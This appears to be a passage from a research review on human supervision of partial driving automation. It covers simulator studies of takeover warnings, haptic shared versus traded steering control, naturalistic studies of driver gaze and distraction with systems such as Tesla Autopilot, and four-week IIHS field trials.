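Drivers who had received 25 warnings over the five drives reacted faster than the others when no warning came, which suggests that the warnings did not mainly teach them to wait for a warning. Their faster reactions may have come from practice rather than greater vigilance, because they had practiced taking over 25 times, while the other group had little reason to take over. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, several months apart, and 35% of the group that received the 25 warnings drove every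 day, compared with 14% of the other group.

The gaze data could reflect either practice with the system's limits or the warnings that came with them. Drivers who encountered the limits spent more time looking at the instrument panel, which Nkusi and colleagues interpret as better monitoring. But the takeover messages appeared on that panel, so these drivers may have been reading a message or waiting for the next one. A third group that encountered the same limits without any warnings would help separate the two effects.

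The Virginia Tech experiment is closer to this, because its emergency came without an alert. Afterwards, drivers kept their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road more, and paid less attention to texts and videos, even though the researchers had told them to expect no more surprises. Their reported trust did not change significantly, so trust ratings can miss a change in how people supervise a car.

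It isn't clear how long this caution would last, since participants made only five more runs. In the Munich simulator, drivers reached a limit of the system about every five minutes, far more often than they would with a good system. As systems improve, drivers will get fewer reminders of what can go wrong, and in four-week trials on highways, drivers already became more distracted over time.

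## Experiments on sharing the steering with the driver

In most of the experiments so far, drivers either steered the car or watched it steer. Researchers call this traded control, because driver and automation take turns. In shared control, both steer at once. The usual form is haptic (touch-based) shared control, in which a motor pulls gently on the steering wheel while the driver holds it. Because the driver is already steering, they can correct the car if it starts to go wrong, without switching anything off. Drivers also keep coordinating their gaze with their hands, which they stop doing when the car steers itself.

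### How the guidance works

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, explain that driver and automation both apply force to the wheel, and the wheel's position still determines where the car goes. The automation works out the wheel angle it wants, for example to stay in the middle of the lane. In the simplest design, the motor then acts like a spring that pulls the wheel toward that angle:

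guidance torque = stiffness × (wanted angle − actual angle)

Torque is twisting force, measured in newton-meters (Nm). Suppose the stiffness is 0.1 Nm per degree, and the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees away from the angle the automation wants:

0.1 Nm per degree × 10 degrees = 1 Nm

Resisting a torque of 1 Nm on a steering wheel 38 centimeters across takes about 5 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of half a liter of water. The driver can feel this force and easily overcome it. With five times the stiffness, the same disagreement between the driver and the automation produces 5 Nm, which would be tiring to hold for long.

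The driver's arms also behave like a spring, and they get stiffer when the driver tenses them. If we ignore the other forces on the wheel, it settles between the two wanted angles, closer to the one with more stiffness behind it:

wheel angle = (driver's stiffness × driver's angle + car's stiffness × car's angle) ÷ (driver's stiffness + car's stiffness)

Suppose the driver wants the wheel at 10 degrees, the car is steering toward 0, and the driver's arms have a stiffness of 0.3 Nm per degree. If the car's stiffness is 0.1, the wheel settles at 7.5 degrees. With a stiffness of 0.3 it settles at 5 degrees, and with 0.9, at 2.5 degrees. Raising the car's stiffness gives it more authority, until the driver can no longer override it. Drivers can take some authority back by tensing their arms, or give it up by relaxing them.

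Choosing the stiffness is difficult because weak guidance does little to keep the car in its lane, while strong guidance is hard to overrule when it is wrong. Abbink and colleagues found that most researchers seemed to have chosen the stiffness by trial and error. One alternative is to vary the stiffness during the drive. Zwaan (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, tested this on 14 drivers, who resisted the wheel less and reported less workload than with constant high stiffness.

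### Better lane keeping, but more collisions with obstacles

*Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (Griffiths and Gillespie, 2005) describes an early experiment with very light guidance. The guidance had a stiffness of about 0.02 Nm per degree, and its torque never exceeded 0.82 Nm. Eleven people drove a simple simulator at 15 mph (24 km/h) along a winding road, with and without guidance, for about five minutes at a time. They had to follow the centerline and steer around 30 obstacles on it. The automation could not detect the obstacles, so it kept pulling the car toward them.

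Participants did this under three conditions. In one, the screen stayed blank unless they pressed a key, which showed the road for one second. In another, they had to identify which of three speakers had played a tone.

| Condition | Reduction in distance from centerline with guidance | Obstacles hit without guidance | Obstacles hit with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal view | 30% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
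| One-second glimpses | 41% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Tone task | 38% | 3.4% | 4.3% |

With guidance, participants also needed 29% less viewing time and responded to the tones 18 milliseconds faster. The distances in the table exclude the stretches near obstacles, where drivers had to leave the centerline. The increase in collisions during the tone task could be due to chance, but the other two increases are statistically significant. Drivers still avoided the great majority of obstacles, although the car would have hit every one if they had not intervened. Even so, light guidance in the wrong direction made obstacles harder to avoid, and this could also happen on the road if the sensors missed something.

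Mulder and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied how 42 people drove through bends in a simulator. With shared control, drivers reversed the direction of the wheel 16% less often than when steering alone, and their largest deviation from the intended path was 11% smaller. Full automation reduced that deviation by 35%, so accuracy on a predictable road is little reason by itself to keep the driver involved. With the light torques used for sharing, however, the car did worse when the driver let go than when the driver and the system steered together.

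### When the guidance suddenly disappears

Drivers may come to rely on the guidance. Petermeijer and colleagues, also at Delft, tested this by switching it off without warning. Their 32 participants steered a simulated car that automatically kept to 100 km/h on an empty single-lane road. Each made five drives of a little over seven minutes, one with none and four with different kinds of guidance.

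Two of the four kinds of guidance were continuous, one twice as strong as the other. The other two acted only when the system predicted that the car would be more than half a meter from the lane center one second later. One stopped as soon as the predicted error fell below half a meter, while the other continued until it fell below 10 centimeters. All four calculated the torque from the predicted path instead of directly from the wheel angle.

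Toward the end of each drive, the guidance switched off 41 meters before a bend. Participants knew this might happen, but not when. The table gives averages across participants, with workload on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Guidance | Average distance from lane center | Largest distance before switch-off | Largest distance after switch-off | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 cm | 77 cm | 46 cm | 35 |
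| Beyond 0.5 m only | 21 cm | 60 cm | 46 cm | 33 |
| From 0.5 m back to 0.1 m | 19 cm | 55 cm | 48 cm | 30 |
| Continuous | 16 cm | 59 cm | 56 cm | 28 |
| Continuous, double strength | 14 cm | 55 cm | 68 cm | 24 |

Continuous guidance kept the car closest to the center on average, but all four kinds of guidance prevented large errors about equally well. After the guidance switched off, drivers who had been using the strongest kind strayed furthest, though they had strayed only 27 centimeters in a similar bend earlier, with the guidance on. Most people using systems that acted only when the car was more than half a meter from the center did not notice the switch-off, since they had been doing nearly all the steering themselves.

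The researchers thought the aftereffects were less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. After the strongest guidance switched off, the car on average came no closer than 3.7 seconds to crossing a lane line, whereas unguided drivers had come within 2.4 seconds during the main part of the drive. But that part lasted about six and a half minutes, so they had many more chances to drift than in the 14 seconds measured around the switch-off. In the same bend, unguided drivers stayed at least 5.2 seconds from the line. Losing the guidance therefore left drivers worse off, though they recovered quickly.

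How people had been holding the wheel also mattered. Drivers who had been pushing against continuous guidance tended to drift toward the inside of the bend when it stopped, presumably because nothing was pushing back any more. Others had almost let go of the wheel, so a system meant to keep drivers steering may have to detect those who leave the steering to the motor.

### Sharing compared with switching

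Few experiments have compared shared and traded control directly. In a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, a sensor failed silently just before a bend. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while all those with ordinary automation ran off the road. This is strong evidence that sharing can help in a silent failure, at least when the driver has almost no time to respond.

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when either the driver or the automation makes an error. Eleven people drove at 36 km/h past ten obstacles per run, and each obstacle came into view about four seconds ahead. Two obstacles were invisible to the driver and another two to the automation. In one version, drivers pressed a button to take over from an autopilot. In a second, the automation took over when it expected a collision. In a third, the driver and the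 automation shared the wheel.

The autopilot version did worst when the automation missed an obstacle, and the second version did worst when the driver could not see one. Shared control gave the best results overall, but it also caused occasional collisions with obstacles that both the driver and the automation could detect, probably because they sometimes tried to avoid them in different ways. Errors were far more common than on a real road, and participants knew to expect them, so they had good reason to stay ready.

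Sharing the steering could also make a Level 3 takeover more gradual. *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* describes a simulator experiment in which 30 people had to avoid a stationary car five or seven seconds ahead, either with the usual abrupt handover or with continued guidance. *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021), which seems to cover the same experiment, reports that guidance improved safety and driver performance but needs to adapt to the urgency of the situation and the driver's intentions.

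### The debate at Delft

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, wrote up a debate they had held in lectures for ten years. Abbink argues for shared control, de Winter for traded control, and Petermeijer then weighs both cases.

Abbink thinks drivers should steer continuously as long as the law holds them responsible for catching the car's mistakes. They can then feel what the automation is about to do and learn where it performs poorly, instead of discovering its limits when it fails. They can also correct it with the fast reflexes people use when walking or cycling. He accepts traded control once carmakers take responsibility for the driving.

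De Winter replies that the benefits in ordinary driving are small. He cites *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* by Melman and colleagues, in which 24 people drove a car 1.8 meters wide between cones 2.2 meters apart. Guidance reduced their average distance from the lane center from 8.7 to 7.4 centimeters but increased their speed from 106 to 113 km/h. Weakening the guidance at high speed prevented the increase in speed.

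If the driver tries to change lanes while the car is steering to stay in its lane, the two push against each other. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because the car can never predict the driver's intentions perfectly. In a study by Kidd and colleagues, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than ACC, partly because they found it uncomfortable. Drivers who find it annoying may switch it off. De Winter also suspects that long-term use could erode steering skills, since research on learning movements has found that physical guidance can interfere with practice.

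It is also unclear whether shared control makes driving less demanding. In the experiment on removing the guidance, rated workload fell as guidance increased, but people spotted red squares on the screen no faster with continuous guidance than without it. The ratings may partly reflect less physical effort. De Winter adds that Volvo's Pilot Assist, which he counts as shared control, needs status lights and warnings to keep hands on the wheel, which can increase workload compared with manual driving. The steering forces can also be too faint to feel, so a driver may not know whether the system is on.

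His argument about emergency steering uses results from another simulator experiment. He supposes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. A thousand emergencies would then lead to 10 collisions if the automation had full control, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Keeping the driver involved would therefore cause far more collisions than it prevented. But this assumes that the automation recognizes almost every emergency, whereas a driver using Level 2 automation is there to handle the hazards it misses. In the same experiment, sharing the steering led to fewer collisions than full automatic control when the automation did nothing or steered the wrong way.

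Petermeijer concludes that traded control suits simple, structured roads, where the car can warn the driver early, while shared control suits more complicated roads, where the automation's limits are hard to predict. He also says there is little evidence for Abbink's claim that physical involvement keeps drivers attentive. Some drivers in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* crashed with their hands on the wheel, which is a reason to doubt the claim, although they were not sharing the steering.

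### Cars that stay on when the driver steers

Carmakers have had to make a similar choice about whether lane centering stays on when the driver steers. Cooperative steering keeps it on as the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane, while other designs switch it off. Switching it off could prevent confusion about who is steering, but it may also discourage drivers from touching the wheel.

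*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,260 American owners who regularly used partial automation. At the time, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were cooperative. Tesla's Autopilot switched off its lane centering when the driver steered, and the driver had to turn it back on. GM's Super Cruise could resume by itself, but only after the driver had returned the car to the center of the lane. The Ford and GM systems allowed hands-free driving on some roads, while the Tesla and Nissan systems required hands on the wheel, so the cooperative and uncooperative pairs each included one hands-free and one hands-on system.

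Owners watched videos of a car like theirs driving with the system on. In one video, the road was clear. In another, the car came up behind a pickup whose trailer was weaving in and out of the next lane, then passed the pickup while it drove close to the line between them. The table shows what owners said they would do with the system still on.

| Response | Tesla (switches off) | GM (switches off) | Ford (stays on) | Nissan (stays on) |
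|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hands on wheel, clear road | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| No hands on wheel, weaving trailer | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| Steer to one side, clear road | 11% | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| Steer to one side, weaving trailer | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |

After adjusting for how often people usually drove hands-free, owners of cooperative systems were 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel near the weaving trailer. The absolute difference was small, about 5% of owners compared with about 10%. Most people in every group said they would have both hands on the wheel. On the clear road, the steering design made no significant difference to hands-free driving.

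In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests that drivers avoid steering if it switches the system off because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again." But most owners in all four groups believed their system stayed on when they steered. Owners may have learned a habit without noticing why, or people who like to steer may be more likely to buy a Ford or Nissan. Intentions are also weaker evidence than field trials that record what drivers do with their hands.

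For cooperative steering, a system must stay on and also let the driver turn the wheel without too much resistance. Mueller and colleagues note that some systems resist so strongly that drivers complain of fighting them. Some carmakers therefore make the resistance fade quickly as the driver turns the wheel. To earn a good safeguard rating from IIHS, a system's lane centering must not discourage the driver from steering. But drivers have little steering to do on a straight highway, and only 13 to 18% of owners in each group said they preferred to be involved in steering. A system that made them steer continuously might keep them more attentive, or they might stop using it.

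Evidence from real vehicles is still limited. Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues (2020) tested three kinds of haptic lane keeping in a truck on a test track, and all three helped drivers stay in their lane about equally well. In another track experiment, which Petermeijer describes, the automation steered uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the system off. With shared control, which drivers preferred, they could correct the steering but felt the wheel push back.

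Neither experiment can show what happens after months of use. In 2011, Abbink and colleagues found little evidence on whether shared control prevents overreliance or preserves skills in the long run, and in 2022 de Winter and colleagues wrote that the debate still rested mainly on simulator studies. A long-term trial could give drivers the same car with either cooperative or switch-off lane centering, to separate the effect of the design from differences between the people who buy each type.

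## Naturalistic studies of where drivers look and what they do

Researchers can film drivers to find out what they do with automation, as opposed to what they intend to do. In these naturalistic studies, people drive without an experimenter in the car. Some researchers lend people a car, while others fit cameras and sensors to cars that people already own. The recordings can cover anything from several days to several years, according to the *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017).

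Drivers in these studies know they are on camera, which could make them behave better than usual. Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, cite earlier research in which people got used to the cameras in less than an hour. But Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, warn that their participants may have driven more cautiously because they were being observed.

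### From video to numbers

In their study for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, Russell and colleagues at Virginia Tech lent ten cars to 120 people, who drove 216,585 miles (about 350,000 km). Cameras recorded the road ahead, the view behind, the driver's face, hands and lap, and the pedals, while other equipment logged speed, braking, lane position and location.

There was too much footage to review closely, so the team drew random 15-second clips. For each driver, they took up to 12 clips with both steering and speed control on, up to 12 with only one on, and up to 12 with neither on although both were available. Trained coders reviewed the 3,430 clips at 15 frames per second and recorded where the driver looked, what else the driver was doing, and the road, traffic and weather conditions.

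Coders can easily be biased if they know when automation is on. In the Utah project, Cooper and colleagues had coders cover the automation icons on the monitor with painter's tape while coding the driver's behavior. The coders then removed the tape and watched the video again, recording only whether automation was on. Coding 297 hours of video took about a year and a half.

Longer clips are more likely to include a secondary task. The Virginia Tech coders saw one in 62% of their 15-second clips, compared with 52% in an earlier American study of ordinary driving that used six-second clips. When they counted only six seconds of each clip, their figure fell to 53%. These percentages are the share of clips that include a secondary task, not the share of time that drivers spend on one, so we can't compare them between studies that used different clip lengths.

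Researchers also define looking away in different ways. *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways* (Anderson, Glaser and Klauer, 2024) used two definitions. The stricter one counted every glance that was not straight ahead as off the road. The other counted glances at the mirrors and the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel as part of driving. The earlier Virginia Tech study treated glances at the mirrors as part of driving but not glances at the instruments, so a driver who checked whether lane centering was still on counted as looking away.

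### Drivers choose when to use automation

Drivers tend to use automation when driving is easy. In the Virginia Tech study, the odds that drivers had more of the automation on were about half as high in rain as in clear weather, and about twice as high on interstates as on roads through business areas. This matters because drivers may also be more willing to pick up a phone when driving is easy.

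Suppose a driver spends 50 minutes on easy roads and 50 minutes on hard ones. They text for 4% of the time on easy roads and 1% on hard roads, whether or not automation is on. They use automation for 45 of the easy minutes and 15 of the hard ones. The share of time spent texting is then

with automation: (45 × 4% + 15 × 1%) ÷ 60 ≈ 3.3%

without automation: (5 × 4% + 35 × 1%) ÷ 40 ≈ 1.4%

Automation appears to more than double texting, even though it has no effect at all in this example.

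Russell's team dealt with this by adjusting their statistics for road type, weather and traffic. Anderson's team chose manual segments that matched the automated ones on factors such as time of day. Both methods depend on recording the right conditions, but some reasons for using automation, such as wanting to send a message, don't appear on video.

Cooper's team instead told drivers to leave automation off for one randomly chosen day each week. The driver in the example would text 2.5% of the time on such a day. This is closer to the figure with automation but still lower, because the day also includes all the hard roads.

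### Ten cars lent to 120 people

In a Virginia Tech study, drivers aged 25 to 54 from the Washington, DC, area each used one of ten cars for four weeks. The cars were two each of the 2017 Audi Q7, 2015 Infiniti Q50, 2016 Mercedes-Benz E350, 2015 Tesla Model S and 2016 Volvo XC90. The drivers had both functions on for 43% of the miles they drove above 40 mph (64 km/h).

| | Both on | One on | Neither on |
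|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with no secondary task | 40.1% | 38.0% | 34.0% |
| Time looking away during clips with a task | 13.2% | 11.2% | 11.7% |

Drivers did secondary tasks slightly less with both functions on, but looked away slightly more when they did them. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one in secondary tasks came very close. The most common task was interacting with a passenger, followed by adjusting or monitoring the instrument panel, some of which was probably part of supervising the car.

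Russell and colleagues found what they called improper use in 247 of the 1,295 clips with both functions on. In most of these, the driver used the system in rain or on a road other than an interstate or divided highway. All five models required hands on the wheel, and drivers had both hands off in only 45 clips, or about 3%.

The cars often failed to detect drivers' hands on the wheel. Coders reviewed 449 alerts that told the driver to steer, and in 331 of them the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. In the other 118, drivers who reacted within five seconds did so in 0.94 seconds on average. A few drivers deliberately ignored the alert to see what would happen, typically while watching the road with their hands hovering near the wheel. Some were explaining the system to a passenger.

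The team also counted 13 crashes and near-crashes with both functions on (0.18 per 1,000 miles) and 7 at speeds above 40 mph with neither on (0.16 per 1,000 miles). With so few events, the team could have detected only a very large difference.

Another 48 people drove a Tesla Model S for about four hours on an interstate route, with a charging stop in the middle. They too did secondary tasks less often with both functions on (65% of clips) than with neither (73%), and looked away more during those tasks (20.8% of the time, against 15.6%). Again, neither difference was significant, but drivers used both functions for 88% of the distance, which left only 66 clips of manual driving for comparison.

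These results are reassuring about people who are new to early systems. They are weaker evidence about modern lane centering because some of the cars steered only as they approached a lane marking, as Rau, Russell and colleagues explain in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a conference paper on the same project. The driver has to keep such a car in the middle of its lane and so has little opportunity to look away for long.

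### Longer glances with Autopilot

Studies of Teslas, which do steer continuously, have more often found that drivers look away from the road more. Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people commuting in a Tesla Model S on a busy interstate for a week. The drivers used Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. Overall, they spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel.

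With Autopilot on, drivers' single glances away from the road were longer, and so was the longest total time they spent looking away within a cluster of glances. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation makes drivers more willing to take unusually long "outlier" glances. Averages can easily hide these glances, which may matter most for safety. Anderson's team cite a 2012 study in which looking away for more than two seconds out of six doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

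In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) studied 16 people driving their own Teslas on free-flowing highways. They coded gaze and hand position as drivers switched Autopilot on, used it steadily, and switched it off. Right after switching it on, drivers looked down and at the center screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%.

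When drivers start to look away immediately, it looks more like a decision to hand part of the job to the car and use the freedom than an effect of fatigue or boredom, which should build up over the trip. Fatigue may still add to the problem later. In a study that modeled glances around 290 Autopilot switch-offs, drivers also looked off the road more with Autopilot on, according to InsideEVs.

Surface streets could be different, since intersections and pedestrians give drivers more reason to look. Anderson and colleagues tested this with recordings of 12 Tesla owners around Washington, DC. They compared 439 thirty-second segments with automation on to 332 with it available but off. In each segment, the driver approached an intersection, turned at one or drove along a stretch without one.

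With automation on, drivers looked away from the road more often and for longer in total. Their average and longest glances away were also longer. This held whether or not glances at the mirrors and instruments counted as looking away, so extra checking of the system can't fully explain it. Drivers also had their hands off the wheel more. They looked away more at speeds below 37 mph (60 km/h), which may be less dangerous than looking away at highway speed but still puts pedestrians at risk.

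The automated and manual segments were imperfectly matched, as drivers went straight through an intersection in 25% of the automated segments but only 15% of the manual ones. The team included intersection type in its analysis, but the sample was only 12 owners of one make of car, so a few people's habits could have a large effect on the results.

### One day a week without automation

The Utah project, whose highway tests of alertness were described earlier, best tests how much drivers' choices distort these comparisons. Cooper and colleagues filmed the 30 participants on their commutes for six to eight weeks. Participants had to drive alone, so they had no passengers to talk to. Each week, the team coded the day without automation and another day with similar weather, when drivers could use automation whenever they liked. On those other days, drivers had it on for an average of more than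 70% of their time on the interstate.

This allowed comparisons of automated driving with stretches that the same people chose to drive by hand, and with days when they had to.

| Behavior with automation on | Compared with manual driving by choice | Compared with days without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Visible fatigue, such as yawning | More | No clear difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |
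| Texting | More | No clear difference |
| Phone calls | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| All secondary tasks combined | More | No clear difference |

The team argues that drivers use automation, and do other things, when driving conditions are easy. Drivers used it less in heavy traffic, bad weather or construction, which supports this argument. If the team had used only the first comparison, they would have concluded that automation makes drivers tired and encourages texting.

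For most behaviors, the average on days when drivers couldn't use automation fell between the averages for automated driving and for manual driving by choice. The imaginary driver who texts on easy roads would show the same pattern even if automation had no effect, texting 3.3% of the time with automation, 2.5% on days without it and 1.4% when choosing to drive manually. Fidgeting was an exception, as drivers fidgeted most on the days without automation.

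A study of 30 people could miss a moderate increase in texting, so the result does not prove that automation has no effect on it. Cooper's team also recorded how much time people spent on tasks, but not how long they looked away during them. A driver might send the same number of messages with automation on but look at the phone for four seconds at a time instead of two. The Utah results are therefore compatible with the longer glances that Gaspar and Carney found.

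### Owners and people who borrow a car

Drivers in both the Virginia Tech and Utah studies borrowed cars and had little or no experience of automation, and owners may behave differently. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) examined this in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, using two sets of Virginia Tech recordings, one of people driving their own cars and one of people who had borrowed a car for four weeks. The owners were more likely to do secondary tasks with automation on than with it off, but the borrowers were not.

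Dunn's team suggested that drivers go through phases. At first, they are learning what the system can do and don't fully trust it, so they behave much as they would in an ordinary car. Once they are used to the system, they become more willing to divert their attention.

This is plausible, but comparing two groups can't show that anyone changed. Someone who chooses to buy a car with automation may already be more inclined to use a phone at the wheel. The cars also differed, and Cooper and colleagues note that the recordings mixed Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Following the same drivers over time as they get used to automation is a better test. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* did this in four-week trials with Volvos and found that, in the second half of the trials, the odds of distraction were higher with automation than in manual driving.

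Researchers need to keep recording manual driving. In the Utah study, texting was rare in the first week and much more common afterwards, but there was no sign that it grew more with automation on than off. Drivers may have become comfortable with an unfamiliar car or stopped thinking about the camera.

In May 2026, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues published a larger analysis, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, which combined four sets of naturalistic recordings: two of drivers experienced with Level 2, one of drivers new to it, and one of drivers in cars without automation. Drivers did secondary tasks more often and for a larger share of the time with Level 2 on than when it was available but off. Drivers new to Level 2 took longer than experienced drivers on tasks that involved the center screen or instrument panel, perhaps because they were still learning the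 controls.

This makes it less likely that the increase in secondary tasks was specific to one group of owners. But some of the recordings may be ones that Dunn's team used in 2019, and drivers again chose when to switch the automation on. Given the Utah results, this choice may account for part of the increase.

### Can drivers look away and still be vigilant?

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They studied what they called functional vigilance, the ability to notice critical signals and to judge when to drive and when to let the car drive. A driver on an empty, straight road who looks at the radio and looks up well before the next junction could be functionally vigilant, even though an eye-tracking study would record a long glance away.

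The team had recordings of Teslas covering 323,384 miles, with Autopilot on for 34.8% of them. They examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and found 8,729 "tricky situations," which could in theory have led to a crash. Several people judged each one until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they decided that the driver had done so in every case. *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, reports that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of cases and responded promptly to it in 4.5%, with the rest classed as "other."

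The study's main weakness is that the team looked for problems only where Autopilot had disengaged. If a truck drifted toward the car while the driver was reading a message, then moved back before the driver looked up, Autopilot would stay on and the team would miss the kind of lapse it needed to find. The team also had no cases of manual driving with which to compare the drivers' responses.

Even a perfect record over this distance leaves room for dangerous lapses. The Teslas covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. When something hasn't happened in a sample, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three events per sample:

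3 ÷ 112,500 miles = 1 per 37,500 miles

The data therefore can't rule out that drivers respond too late to a tricky situation once every 37,500 miles, a distance many drivers cover in a few years.

The journalist Edward Niedermeyer raises other objections in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*. MIT recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, where he thinks many people would want to make Autopilot look safe. Those who borrowed MIT's cars had to pass background checks and got more training than an ordinary buyer. Niedermeyer acknowledges that Fridman's team disclosed several limits, including the lack of teenage drivers and the possibility that vigilance would decline over a longer period.

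Fridman's team also suggested that drivers stayed vigilant partly because Autopilot was imperfect and they had learned its faults by experimenting with it. This fits the simulator experiment in Munich, where drivers who had experienced the system's limits reacted faster to a silent failure. If the suggestion is right, drivers may not stay as vigilant with better systems.

### Which differences hold up

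| Study | Drivers | Difference with automation on |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues (2018) | 120 borrowers, five models | No clear change in tasks or time looking away |
| Gaspar and Carney | 10 commuters, Tesla | Longer single glances and clusters of glances |
| Morando and colleagues | 16 owners, Tesla | More looking down and at the screen, more hands-free driving |
| Anderson and colleagues | 12 owners, Tesla, surface streets | More and longer glances away, more hands-free driving |
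| Cooper and colleagues | 30 borrowers, five models | More radio; more texting only against manual driving by choice |
| Dunn and colleagues | Owners and borrowers | More secondary tasks among owners only |
| Klauer and colleagues (2026) | Four sets of recordings | More secondary tasks, for a larger share of the time |

Longer glances are the more consistent finding. They appeared on highways and surface streets, and among both owners and people who drove a Tesla for a week. But the evidence comes almost entirely from Teslas, and the three studies included only 38 drivers in total.

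The results on secondary tasks depend more on who was driving and what the researchers compared. Drivers' freedom to choose when to use automation can't explain all of the disagreement, because drivers in the first Virginia Tech study had that choice too and did no more tasks with automation on. Familiarity and the quality of the steering are likelier reasons for that result. In Utah, the results for the same drivers on the same roads differed depending on which manual driving the researchers used for comparison.

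If continuous steering lets drivers look at a screen for longer before they feel uneasy, the risk may go up even when they don't make more phone calls or send more messages.

### Hands-free cars and newer systems

Almost all of these cars required hands on the wheel. Only one of the 30 Utah drivers had the Cadillac with Super Cruise, so that project provides little evidence about hands-free driving. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer recorded 14 drivers using Super Cruise and found that they had both hands off the wheel for more than 75% of the time it was on.

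That is far more than in Virginia Tech's cars, but these drivers were doing what the system allows. A driver who takes both hands off the wheel in a Volvo that requires them may have stopped supervising. In a hands-free Cadillac, researchers can infer very little about attention from the driver's hands, so they have to rely on gaze, as Super Cruise does when it uses a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road.

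Drivers can learn to satisfy either kind of monitoring with very little effort, for example by glancing up just long enough to prevent an alert or by touching the wheel and letting go again. Gershon calls these responses "check behaviors," according to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics. In Utah, Cooper and colleagues saw some drivers get more than one warning a minute and treat the warnings as a nuisance, silencing them with a little pressure on the wheel or a quick look ahead. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed how 14 drivers new to Autopilot adapted to such reminders over a month.

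Drivers' brief checks of the road make gaze data harder to interpret. A monitor that interrupts long glances away from the road should reduce those glances, the measure on which earlier studies found the clearest effect. But a driver who looks up for half a second between messages may take in very little. Researchers would have to measure how long drivers look back at the road, as well as how long they look away.

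Most of the evidence is also getting old. *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025) notes that earlier research mainly covered the first versions of Level 2, sometimes with drivers who were new to the car. The foundation is working with Virginia Tech on recordings of more than 230 drivers in cars with Level 2, each followed for up to 18 months. They plan to examine whether people switch automation on because they are getting drowsy or are about to do something distracting, a question that comparisons with manual driving have not settled.

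## Four-week trials of how driver behavior changes

IIHS and MIT's AgeLab have run trials that follow the same drivers as they get used to automation. Each participant borrowed a car fitted with cameras and drove it as their own for four weeks, so the researchers could compare each driver's later trips with their first ones.

### Ten drivers in a Volvo

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, followed ten people in a Volvo S90. These drivers could use ACC alone or Pilot Assist, which adds lane centering and requires hands on the wheel. The team counted drivers as disengaged when they used a phone or the car's electronics by hand, or had both hands off the wheel.

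After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected version of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). With ACC alone, they were about as disengaged as in manual driving, or less so.

The first version of the announcement had lower figures (more than 2 times and more than 12 times) and described 20 drivers. IIHS then found errors in how coders had labeled the Volvo video, so the team recoded all of it and recalculated the results. The team also withdrew the results for the other ten drivers, who had used a Range Rover Evoque with ACC but no lane centering. The Evoque data had no apparent errors, but nobody had checked them as thoroughly. *Behavior Change over Time When Driving with Adaptive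 Cruise Control* (2022) probably covers those ten. In that study, overall disengagement rose more with ACC than in manual driving, but hands-off driving and phone handling became more likely only in manual driving.

The trials report their results as odds ratios. The odds of a behavior are the time spent doing it divided by the time spent not doing it, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. For a rare behavior, such as hands-off driving, an odds ratio of 3 means roughly "three times as likely," but for a common behavior the ratio exaggerates the change. If drivers go from eating 25% of the time to 50%, the time they spend eating doubles but the odds triple.

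### Two more groups

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, reanalyzed the original ten drivers as group A. It added ten people who drove the same two cars after one software update (group B) and nine who drove them after two (group C). The team now also counted eating, grooming and handling objects as visual-manual tasks, in addition to using phones and the car's controls. They analyzed only driving above 25 mph (40 km/h) on limited-access highways. *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation* (Reagan, Hu and colleagues, 2019) had found that drivers in these trials used automation most on interstates and similar roads.

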